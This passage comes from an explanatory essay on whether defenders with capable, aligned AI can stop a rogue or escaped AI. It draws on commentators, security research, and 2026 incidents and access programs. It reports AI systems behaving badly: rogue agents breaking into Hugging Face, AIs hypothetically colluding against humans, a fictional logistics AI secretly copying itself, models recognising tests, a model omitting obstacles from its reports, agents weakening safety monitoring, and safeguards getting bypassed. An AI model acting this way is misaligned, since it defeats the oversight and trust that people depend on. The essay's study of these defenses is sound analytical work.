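Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks such a deal would be worthless. Humans couldn't check or enforce a superintelligence's promise, so the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful. If they asked for tools to verify the deal, the AI would supply ones that didn't really work. Finnveden is less certain and favors offering deals. But Finnveden puts the chance that humans would make a large enough offer below 50%, even if it would save them. People might also be unable to tell which AI was honestly accusing the others. Davidson accepts that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals and that humans might not,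 but notes that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement.

For a bank or cloud provider, the practical danger is that its AI lets a rogue system through. The reply to Finnveden is strongest here, because letting the system through would be a small favor with a real risk of exposure. An AI that reports an intruder can stay in use, while one that helps might gain nothing if the intruder is later caught. This reasoning works best if the two AIs have different goals, so a defender that runs a copy of the rogue model can't rely on it.

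### Defenders have to follow rules

An aligned defender works under restrictions that a rogue AI can ignore. The rogue AI can use stolen card numbers, lie to an employee or threaten to publish someone's private messages, and a bank can't do the same in return. In the United States and many other countries, a company generally commits a crime if it breaks into someone else's computer, even to remove an intruder. Defenders also need approval for changes that might interrupt important services. Patching software and building defenses can take years for schools, hospitals and water treatment systems, according to Gulf News.

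The obligation to avoid harming customers also puts defenders at a disadvantage. Suppose a cloud provider gets a million new accounts a month and a rogue AI opens 100 of them. Even a very good detector, which flags 99% of the rogue accounts and only 1% of the honest ones, will flag 99 rogue accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly one flagged account in a hundred belongs to the AI. If the provider closes them all, it loses about 10,000 honest customers, while the AI loses very little and can try again under different names.

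This restriction makes defense more expensive but not impossible. If people spent half an hour checking each flagged account, the provider would need about 30 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford. A capable, aligned AI could do much of the checking faster. The provider could also limit what new accounts can do until someone has checked them, which is less harmful than closing the accounts.

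Buterin prefers protecting potential victims to hunting attackers. Kokotajlo thinks the right mix of the two varies from case to case. He points out that society deals with murder mainly by finding murderers, because giving everyone body armor would be impractical. Incumbents can protect their own systems, but they usually have to ask the police to go after a rogue AI running on someone else's computers, and that takes time.

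Davidson's best answer is that law also makes cooperation easier. People who intend to keep respecting courts and contracts can use them to make credible promises. An AI that openly plans to break the law and lie its way to power has no such institutions to rely on. Davidson compares this to revolutions, after which the winning faction often turns on itself because it has undermined the rule of law. He was discussing deals between AIs, but a rogue AI would have a similar problem with human helpers, who couldn't sue it for unpaid wages. It could avoid this by paying in advance, though it would then have to trust the helpers.

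### Many copies of a human-level AI

Karnofsky argues that AIs wouldn't have to be smarter than people to defeat them. In 2022, he estimated that there could be several hundred million copies of a human-level AI, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the cost of training and running one. He writes in Cold Takes that this would be over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy could do the job of a highly paid scientist, programmer or trader, he argues, they might build a virtual economy at least as large as the human one. Amodei has similarly warned that powerful AI could amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" and pose a grave threat to national security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

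The copies might not need to escape. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could exploit security holes in their own company's servers and appear to be working on company business while using the servers as a headquarters, recruiting people and sending money to outside accounts. This route avoids the identity checks and payment problems that an escaped copy would face, because the company already pays for the servers' electricity.

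An escaped AI could also do more with a small amount of hardware than the number of loaded copies might suggest, because one copy can usually work on many separate tasks at once. If 64 processors could support 100 agents, the AI would have a team from the beginning. But equally efficient software would let the provider in the earlier example run 100,000 agents on the 64,000 processors it set aside for security, so the ratio between the two sides would not change.

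The incumbents' lead in processors is therefore the main reply to the numbers argument. Karnofsky's scenario overcomes that lead by assuming that most of the AIs humans use for help join the other side. Without that assumption, his argument gives incumbents a reason for optimism. He adds, however, that if humans moved slowly and ran few AIs, a single AI could make many copies of itself with little competition for server space.

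### Amodei's forecast

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comes closest to predicting when rogue agents could seize resources on a large scale. He feared that by some time between March and September 2027, a swarm could be capable of building a persistent, internet-wide botnet, which he thought might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not say that a swarm would probably build one.

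Amodei starts from the Hugging Face incident, in which he says the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He expects much more capable swarms soon because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He wants companies to slow down, and believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

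Security experts mostly objected to the leap from one break-in to a takeover of the whole internet. Sabin quotes Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify, who considers a complete takeover nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and said people can invent endless plots if they don't have to show how each step works. Sabin also notes that the OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers, which block dangerous activity, turned off. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI, told Gulf News that the incident showed negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue.

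A swarm could do a lot of harm without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. The internet's variety offers less protection if thousands of companies depend on the same product. In 2024 a cybersecurity firm accidentally released a faulty update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

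Sourbut estimates that ordinary cybercrime already costs more each year than the damage Amodei forecasts. The word "persistent" in Amodei's forecast is more worrying, because a botnet that defenders could not remove would give a rogue AI a lasting supply of computers, though many hijacked devices would be too weak to run a large model.

The forecast includes little about how defenders with comparable AI would respond. Amodei doesn't seem to think they would be helpless, since he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that well-directed AI would probably be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. His case for slowing down is therefore compatible with Buterin's view that defenders could succeed if they had enough time.

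### Which arguments grant that defenders have comparable AI

Kokotajlo and Demski argue that defenders would not have comparable AI they could trust, because any very capable systems they owned would secretly work for the other side. Finnveden's argument about cooperation also assumes there is no aligned superintelligence. Karnofsky's argument is similar, although it sounds like one about numbers, because the AIs that win in it include the ones that were supposed to protect people. These four arguments give little reason to think that a bank with a capable and aligned AI would lose to a small escaped system. Kokotajlo has a separate worry about a six-month lag, where he grants that the defenders' AI is aligned but denies that it is comparable.

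Yudkowsky's question and the argument from legal restrictions still apply when defenders have an aligned AI as capable as the attacker's. A company can have an excellent model but never use it to build the necessary tool, or build the tool but wait months for permission to use it. Amodei's forecast fits in neither group, because he doesn't specify what the defenders have.

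## The case that the answer differs by route

The optimists and pessimists mostly argue about whether defense wins in general, but other writers doubt that this question has one answer. For example, the same AI would not give equal protection to a bank that can hold a suspicious payment for a day and a hospital that can't switch off its computers to update them.

Even within cybersecurity, a large survey of the arguments did not reach one overall answer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the paper behind a report by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. It then considers how AI might change each one and predicts 44 effects, some of which help attackers and some defenders.

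### Layers of defense and the single domain theorem

Barten and Martin (2025) ask a broader question: whether AI that does what its operators intend could stop another AI capable of taking over the world. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, published their analysis, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, in July 2025. They rate biology as strongly favoring offense and cybersecurity as moderately favoring it. They are unsure about propaganda, persuasion of individuals and competition for money, and think physical defense depends on context. They call the ratings speculative and support them with short lists of considerations and no data.

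They propose overlapping several imperfect defenses so that one catches what another misses. This is often called the Swiss cheese model, because stacked slices can block a path even though each has holes. Buterin's multiplication of partial health measures relies on the same idea. Barten and Martin illustrate it with LogiCore-7, a fictional logistics AI that passes its alignment tests while secretly seeking more control over its network. It hides copies of itself in neighboring systems and breaks into the controls of partner warehouses. One monitor detects unusual encrypted traffic, another detects excessive computing use, and an advisory AI connects the two alerts in time for people to isolate the servers. The story shows how layers could work, but it isn't evidence that real alarms would go off in time.

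Layered defenses can fail if an attacker needs to win in only one area. Under Barten and Martin's single domain theorem, the whole defense fails if offense can beat defense in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This follows almost directly from the word "sufficient", so the disagreement is about which domains are sufficient. Barten and Martin say they don't know how strong an AI would have to be in one domain to take over, though they think an extremely deadly bioweapon might be enough.

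The same reasoning applies to an escaped copy that is only trying to gain resources. Suppose it can't pass any bank's identity check but can hack thousands of servers. The banks' checks would then make much difference only if those servers were too weak to run the model and the AI still had to rent processors.

### What a defensive AI may legally do

Barten and Martin also argue that what a defensive AI can legally do depends on what kind of organization runs it, because its owner is liable for its actions. They describe five possibilities.

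| Legal form | What it may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI security company | Protect its clients' systems against clear attacks | Few legal options on other people's servers |
| AI police | Use wider powers within the state's territory | Can act only once an attacker breaks the law |
| AI army | Act against threats abroad, under the law of war | Usually can't act against the state's own citizens, and may start a war |
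| AI security service | Run secret operations at home or abroad, possibly outside local law | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
| AI sovereign | Do anything the constitution allows, as the government or a leader's close adviser | May need a democratic mandate, which voters might refuse |

Most incumbents are in the same position as the security company, which needs help from others once a rogue AI moves to servers its clients don't own.

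The answer also depends on whether the AI's owner wants it stopped. If the owner of a dangerous AI wants it to take over, or doesn't believe it is dangerous, Barten and Martin think perhaps only an official police AI could intervene, and only after a crime. A rogue AI is an easier case because its developer would normally want it stopped, but the developer still has to notice that a copy is missing and tell the right people.

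Barten and Martin conclude that the balance remains uncertain, and that humanity could face an existential threat in a world of many AIs even if someone solved alignment. Seth Herd argued in the comments that such defenses could work against roughly human-level AI but not against a superintelligence that invents new strategies, so they would provide months or years of safety. That could still be long enough to catch an escaped copy of a less capable model.

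### Why more effort can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance depends on how much both sides invest as well as on the domain, even if they always invest equal amounts. A single rating for a domain, such as "moderately offense-dominant", doesn't show this. They compare it to building a wall along a border. An army can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

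They apply the idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers don't. Suppose a program has ten undiscovered flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If N is the number of flaws, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's, and neither effort exceeds N, the attacker can expect this many usable flaws:

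A × (N − D) / N

If each side spends one unit, the attacker finds one flaw and there is a 90% chance that the defender missed it, for an average of 0.9 usable flaws. With five units each, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has missed half of them on average, which leaves 2.5. With nine units each, the average falls back to 0.9, and with ten it falls to zero. Better search tools for everyone would therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

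Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever four conditions hold. First, attackers gain almost nothing at a point that defenders fully cover. Second, defenders can eventually cover every point. Third, attackers can exploit the gaps until then. Fourth, the attack as a whole makes some progress if it succeeds at even one point, and fails if it succeeds at none.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every point. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one missile, about two of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and about 20 of 100 get past 100 interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) for future work, but it looks more like missile defense than like bug-hunting, because there is no end to the lies an attacker can write. A filter that stops 99% of fraudulent messages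 lets through ten out of 1,000 and 100 out of 10,000.

A newly escaped AI would not match the defenders' effort. If they searched ten times as hard, the AI's best result in the ten-flaw example would fall from 2.5 usable flaws to 0.25. But the AI could choose a program that defenders had neglected.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen when they use similar AI tools. *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) describes how the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find two serious flaws in the programming language PHP in August 2026. Days later, the firm Wiz independently found the same flaws with a Google model, although they had been in the code for more than a decade. This is only one case, but it suggests that different companies' models may search in similar ways.

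Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that "the defects are finite". But it also warned that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs might then multiply faster than anyone could find them.

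The model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Many organizations can't. Sprague (2026), in *AI floods security teams with findings*, argues that AI is flooding security teams with reports of flaws and that the advantage lies in what happens after the reports arrive. Sprague runs HackerOne, which sells services for handling such reports, so the company benefits if customers worry about them. But *Examine Your Assumptions* also describes reports piling up faster than open-source projects can fix the flaws. Under the formula, a defender that finds nine of the ten flaws but fixes only five leaves an equally hard-working attacker with 4.5 usable flaws instead of 0.9.

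Attackers may still be in the period when better tools help them. *Examine Your Assumptions* cites figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) showing that attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025. These figures fit the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, but they would also fit a lasting advantage for attackers.

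### Whether the concept is too coarse

A more basic objection is that the offense-defense balance is too vague to guide decisions. The Course Correct, a blog about catastrophic risks, calls belief in a single balance the most important misconception about the subject. Any balance applies only to a particular attacker, defender and objective. In the blog's example, an invader who wants half of a mountainous country must spend three times as much as the defender, but an invader who wants all of it need only match the defender's spending, because the defender's small population can't cover the whole territory.

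Strengthening one defense can also shift the attack elsewhere. In the same example, a country builds walls to keep out a neighbor's army. Another neighbor has biological weapons that it never dared to use, because the disease might spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear. A less dramatic shift could happen on the financial route. If large banks tightened their checks, they would be safer, but a rogue AI might get just as much money by opening an account at a cryptocurrency exchange with lax checks.

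The result can also depend on what counts as a successful defense. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended computers in live contests. When defenders also had to keep their services running, there was no statistically significant difference between their success rate and the rate at which attackers broke in. A bank has to meet this stricter standard because turning off its computers would keep intruders out but also stop it from serving customers.

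Defenders on the same route also differ. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws on work by Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology, and argues that the balance between attack and defense depends on what it costs an organization to build and manage the necessary skills. Rich organizations could use AI to automate detection and repair while others fell further behind.

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defended the concept against similar complaints from scholars of war. They defined it narrowly as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory compared with the cost of the defender's forces, and argued that researchers can measure it. Garfinkel and Dafoe partly agree with the critics and often prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance instead of "the" balance. The concept remains useful for narrow questions,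 such as how much it costs to open a fraudulent account at a particular bank compared with how much the bank would have to spend to prevent it.

The balance between offense and defense is harder to predict than to define. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe recall that before the First World War most analysts failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favored defense, even though armies already had both.

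### Directing AI labor to defense early

If better tools help attackers first, defenders need a head start. In the ten-flaw example, an attacker who spent five units would have one usable flaw if the defender had already spent eight, compared with 2.5 if the defender had also spent five. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the general case for using AI to get this kind of head start. He describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps developers build still more capable AI. In the other, people use AI they can safely control to improve alignment, measure risks and strengthen the world's defenses, which lets them safely use more capable AI. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

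Much of this work would directly affect a rogue AI's routes to resources. AI could secure software, watch for rogue activity and detect manipulation. Ordinary AIs would also compete for money a rogue AI might otherwise earn, though Carlsmith doubts that this is the best place for safety efforts. One reason for doubt, given by Barten and Martin, is that law-abiding AIs compete only for legal income, so theft remains open to the rogue.

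Carlsmith thinks the best time for this work is a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve defenses greatly but can't yet overpower humanity. If developers can slow down only briefly, he suggests they consider doing so then. He acknowledges that the sweet spot may not exist, or may pass too quickly to be useful. People may also be unable to judge the AI's work, and a misaligned AI could sabotage it, as Demski fears. Companies might not invest enough. Carlsmith takes these problems seriously but thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labor before making a real effort to use it.

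A head start helps defenders more on some routes than on others. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the patch, the improvement lasts. But a filter for fraudulent messages needs constant work, because a rogue AI can write new messages every day.

### Four questions for each route

On this view, four features seem to matter most in making a route easy or hard to defend. The first is whether the defender controls a gate, meaning a step that the rogue AI can't avoid and where the defender can refuse it. Banks and cloud providers have gates, but nobody has one that can stop an AI from persuading people. A gate is also less useful if the AI can get the same thing elsewhere, so a strict bank does little to stop an AI that can use a careless exchange.

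Comparable AI should help defenders most when checking a claim is easier than faking it. A software maker can often confirm a reported flaw by running a test, then run it again to see if the patch works. A photograph of a passport is harder to rely on, because image generators improve along with the tools for detecting their output. A bank that can check the passport number against the issuing government's records depends much less on those tools.

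It also matters whether an error can be reversed. If a bank freezes an honest customer's account, it can unfreeze it, so it can act on weak evidence. Switching off a hospital's network by mistake could kill people. Failures to stop a rogue AI also differ in how reversible they are. A cloud provider can shut down a server that it wrongly rented to a rogue AI, but it can't delete a copy that the AI has already sent elsewhere.

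Finally, defenders may not have to defend every site. Although the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that an attacker may need only one critical flaw while defenders have to fix them all, most attacks take several steps, and each step gives defenders a chance to notice.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how much defenders depend on sharing those warnings. If nothing they learn at one site helps at another, the protection at each site shrinks toward zero as they spread their spending over more sites. If every warning helps everywhere, the number of sites doesn't matter. Real defenders are somewhere in between, and Bono argues that they probably share too little, because each company pays for its own share of the work while everyone benefits. Sharing also can't prevent the initial damage when an attacker compromises a supplier and reaches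 all its customers at once. But if a rogue AI tries one cloud provider after another, sharing could turn each failed attempt into a warning for the next provider.

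## Whether defenders will have comparable AI

Most of the arguments so far depend on the assumption that banks and hospitals could have AI about as capable as the rogue system. In late 2026, whether they do depends largely on whether the rogue AI is a copy of an unreleased model, a model that anyone can pay to use, or an open-weight model.

### How far apart the models are

Defenders would be best placed against an open-weight model, because they can rent a better one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days an open-weight model lagged by finding when a public commercial model first matched its score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before.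 The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap seems to be wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models for the research group Epoch AI and found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

These figures describe open-weight models running on expensive hardware. A September Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, estimated the overall gap at about 4.4 months. Kimi K3, one of the strongest models in that report, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more processors for running it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. An open-weight model running on a single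 hacked server would therefore be well over four months behind. So would a hospital's AI if the hospital insisted on running it on site to protect patient records.

If the rogue AI is a copy of a public model, a bank can rent the same model and run far more copies of it. Each copy would have the same raw ability as the rogue AI, though it might refuse to do things that the rogue AI would do.

Defenders are worst off against an unreleased model. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. It gave one to selected partners in April and made such models generally available in June. A copy that escaped in February would have been about two months ahead of those partners and four months ahead of everyone else. But Anthropic would have had the same model and many more processors than the copy, and could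 have helped search for it or given banks early access to the model.

AI also advances more in a few months than it used to. In November METR, which had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a four-month delay leaves defenders as far behind as an eight-month delay would have before. However, the estimate covers only one company, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for it.

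### Whether a six-month lag is fatal

Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose, while Davidson thought they would have time because physical infrastructure is slow to build. METR's estimate strengthens Kokotajlo's argument, since he agreed with Buterin that slower progress would leave more room for defensive technology. It barely weakens Davidson's argument, because factories take time to build even with excellent designs.

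How much a lag harms a bank or cloud provider depends on the task. If the rogue AI's model can find software flaws that the defenders' model can't, a six-month lag leaves those flaws open for a long time. The lag matters much less when a bank checks a passport number against government records.

Kokotajlo also doubted that people would be willing to use the second-best AI. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company's nearest rival is a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, and Kokotajlo argued that American leaders wouldn't and shouldn't trust a DeepCent tool to check for manipulation. By Raschka's figures, an American hospital that wants to run its own model is about three months behind the public frontier, or about six if similar distrust leads it to rule out Chinese models.

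Davidson thought that if Buterin's argument was correct, it would be much less worrying if only one company solved alignment, since its AI could protect people from the other companies' AIs. He also saw the argument as a reason to oppose merging all the companies into one project. If that project's AI were misaligned, nobody would have a slightly weaker but trustworthy AI to fall back on.

### Who gets the stronger models first

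AI companies have tried to give defenders a lead by letting security teams use new models before the public can. Anthropic's program, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike. JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

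In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, adding the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This is sensible because an intruder at a careless partner might gain use of the model, but it also excludes the organizations with the weakest security.

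OpenAI's Daybreak program started in June. A system called Trusted Access for Cyber controls who may use it. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically to find flaws and build working attacks, so testers can prove a flaw is dangerous. Users of the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber must verify their identity and sign legal statements that their work is authorized, according to Business Today's *OpenAI makes GPT 5.6 cyber less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers*.

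OpenAI restricted access more as its models became stronger. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, at first to only some Daybreak Red customers. It rated the model "Critical", its highest level of cybersecurity risk. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* names Mozilla, Cisco and the security company Palo Alto Networks among the early users. On OpenAI's test of whether a model can exploit specified flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

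Both programs are small compared with the need. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing then had about 200 partners. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* that OpenAI's program had about 2,000 approved organizations in September. Even if "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000, the two programs together reached about 1% of that number.

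The other 99% still have strong public models. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI rates the publicly available GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity as well. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans code and suggests repairs using its public models. But a defender who rents a model can lose it for reasons unrelated to security. Anthropic has reported a US export-control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A bank whose defenses relied on either would have needed a substitute quickly.

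### When safeguards refuse defenders

Public models have safeguards against misuse that can block defenders as well as criminals. Suppose a hospital's security tester asks a model to write a program that exploits a flaw in a patient database. The tester wants to show managers that the flaw is serious enough to justify taking the database offline for repairs. A thief could send the same request, so a filter that checks only the request can't distinguish between them. The AI company has to refuse both, help both, or find out who is asking, which is why the restricted programs rely on identity checks.

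In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model with its normal safeguards, completed 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests. With Daybreak Blue access it completed 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The requests were unusually sensitive, so the general model may still be useful for reviewing code or investigating an intrusion. But the results suggest that most defenders can't get much help with the most aggressive kinds of testing.

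Better filters would reduce the problem, but they are hard to build. Amodei says Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology miss very little, so they block a significant amount of harmless research, despite months of work to improve them. In its June announcement, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had cybersecurity safeguards strong and precise enough for the general release of a model like Mythos. Later that month, Anthropic released such models with stronger safeguards than before.

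A rogue AI could run without many of these restrictions. Filters are often separate programs that check what goes into and out of a model, so copying the model's weights doesn't automatically copy the filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the Claude models that broke into outside companies were running without the safeguards on its released models, as is standard in tests of hacking ability. Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* quotes a company statement that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's engineers from analyzing the attack on their own company, the engineers switched to a Chinese open-weight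 model.

Filters should hinder defenders less on the financial and persuasion routes. A filter is unlikely to block a bank's request for a model to look for strange payments. It might block a request for 500 forged passports to test the bank's own detector, but the bank could probably get test forgeries elsewhere.

### From permission to daily use

An organization can have access to an excellent model and do very little with it. Anthropic reported that every Glasswing member was using Mythos Preview on a large scale within weeks. But the members include some of the richest technology companies, with engineers who could start at once, so their speed is poor evidence that a small bank or a town council would move as quickly.

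In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to help people who protect essential services. The money pays for training and technical support as well as cheaper access to models. OpenAI apparently expects that many of these organizations would need more than a free account to use the models well. Even for Anthropic's partners, dealing with flaws is now a bigger bottleneck than finding them.

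Small organizations don't necessarily have to adopt AI themselves. OpenAI lets companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its security models into their own products, and many of the newer Glasswing partners maintain software that thousands of others use. A clinic could benefit by installing an ordinary update. This works well for flaws in widely used software, but a supplier can't easily stop a clinic from using weak passwords like those that let Anthropic's models into companies during the Irregular tests.

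The number of approved customers is therefore a poor measure of how well-defended most organizations are. It is an even worse measure of their defenses against fraud, because Glasswing and Daybreak are mainly for software security. A bank's software team might have a model that the employees who check new customers have never used.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen their defenses before criminals can do it.

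The buffer exists because the first model with a dangerous ability is expensive to train, but it is temporary because later models with the same ability are much cheaper. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Trying to keep such an ability out of the wrong hands forever would require increasing surveillance and become less effective over time. Toner would rather accept that it will spread and use the delay to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for reducing the harm an ability does once it is widely available.

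Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by having companies delay the release of new abilities, particularly in open-weight form, and by getting better at predicting which dangerous abilities are coming, so that preparation starts earlier. That preparation could include steps that don't involve AI, such as teaching power grid operators about new kinds of attack or planning how to recover from one.

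Glasswing is close to a real test of the idea. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months of June 2026, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. That would give partners with access since April eight to fourteen months to prepare. Organizations that had to wait for the June release would have about two months less. The lead can be much shorter in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a commercial model that had been public for only 64 days at the time.

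Toner's argument assumes that attackers get a new ability last. This is reasonable for criminals who wait for an open-weight model, but a rogue AI might be the first system to have the ability. Defenders' lead time, the interval between their getting an ability and a rogue AI getting it, would then be negative. Toner says the argument doesn't cover loss of control, and is much less confident that adaptation would work there. Adaptation still has some value against an escaped frontier model, because no intruder can use a flaw that has already been fixed.

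### Whether defenders can trust their own AI

Even a bank with the best model available needs that model to act in the bank's interests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk that misalignment in its models could lead to a catastrophe. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would limit the harm from milder problems. But if a model had severe hidden misalignment in all situations, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe.

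METR published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But they believed this was mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them suspect that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

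Defenders need more capable models to keep up with a rogue AI, but if limited ability is the main reason to think today's models are safe, that reason weakens as models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

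More thorough testing may not settle the matter, because the models sometimes recognize a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned models may recognize tests more often than researchers realize, and behave differently when they do. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no established way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. A good score might mean only that training taught the model to do well on that kind of test.

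Smaller failures matter to defenders too. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. If a security team's AI repairs nine flaws, fails on the tenth and doesn't report the failure, the team may leave that flaw open for months, whatever the AI's motives. In October OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

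Some results are more encouraging. When OpenAI ran its security models without the usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its permitted limits in 5.51% of runs, while GPT-6 Cyber, which is better at hacking, did so in 0.07%. Defenders can also test much of an AI's work, such as a software patch, without knowing the AI's motives.

A team that doesn't fully trust its AI can have a person approve each change the AI suggests. This would catch some mistakes and some sabotage, but if the AI finds an intruder overnight when no one is on duty, it can't make changes to stop the intruder until someone approves them.

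## Whether defenders notice and respond in time

Even a bank or cloud provider with a capable, trustworthy AI can lose to an intruder if nobody acts on the AI's warnings. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday and continued the attack until Monday. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all published detailed accounts. Both companies had security monitoring and access to strong models, so the case is a good test of how quickly such defenders respond.

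### The warnings inside OpenAI

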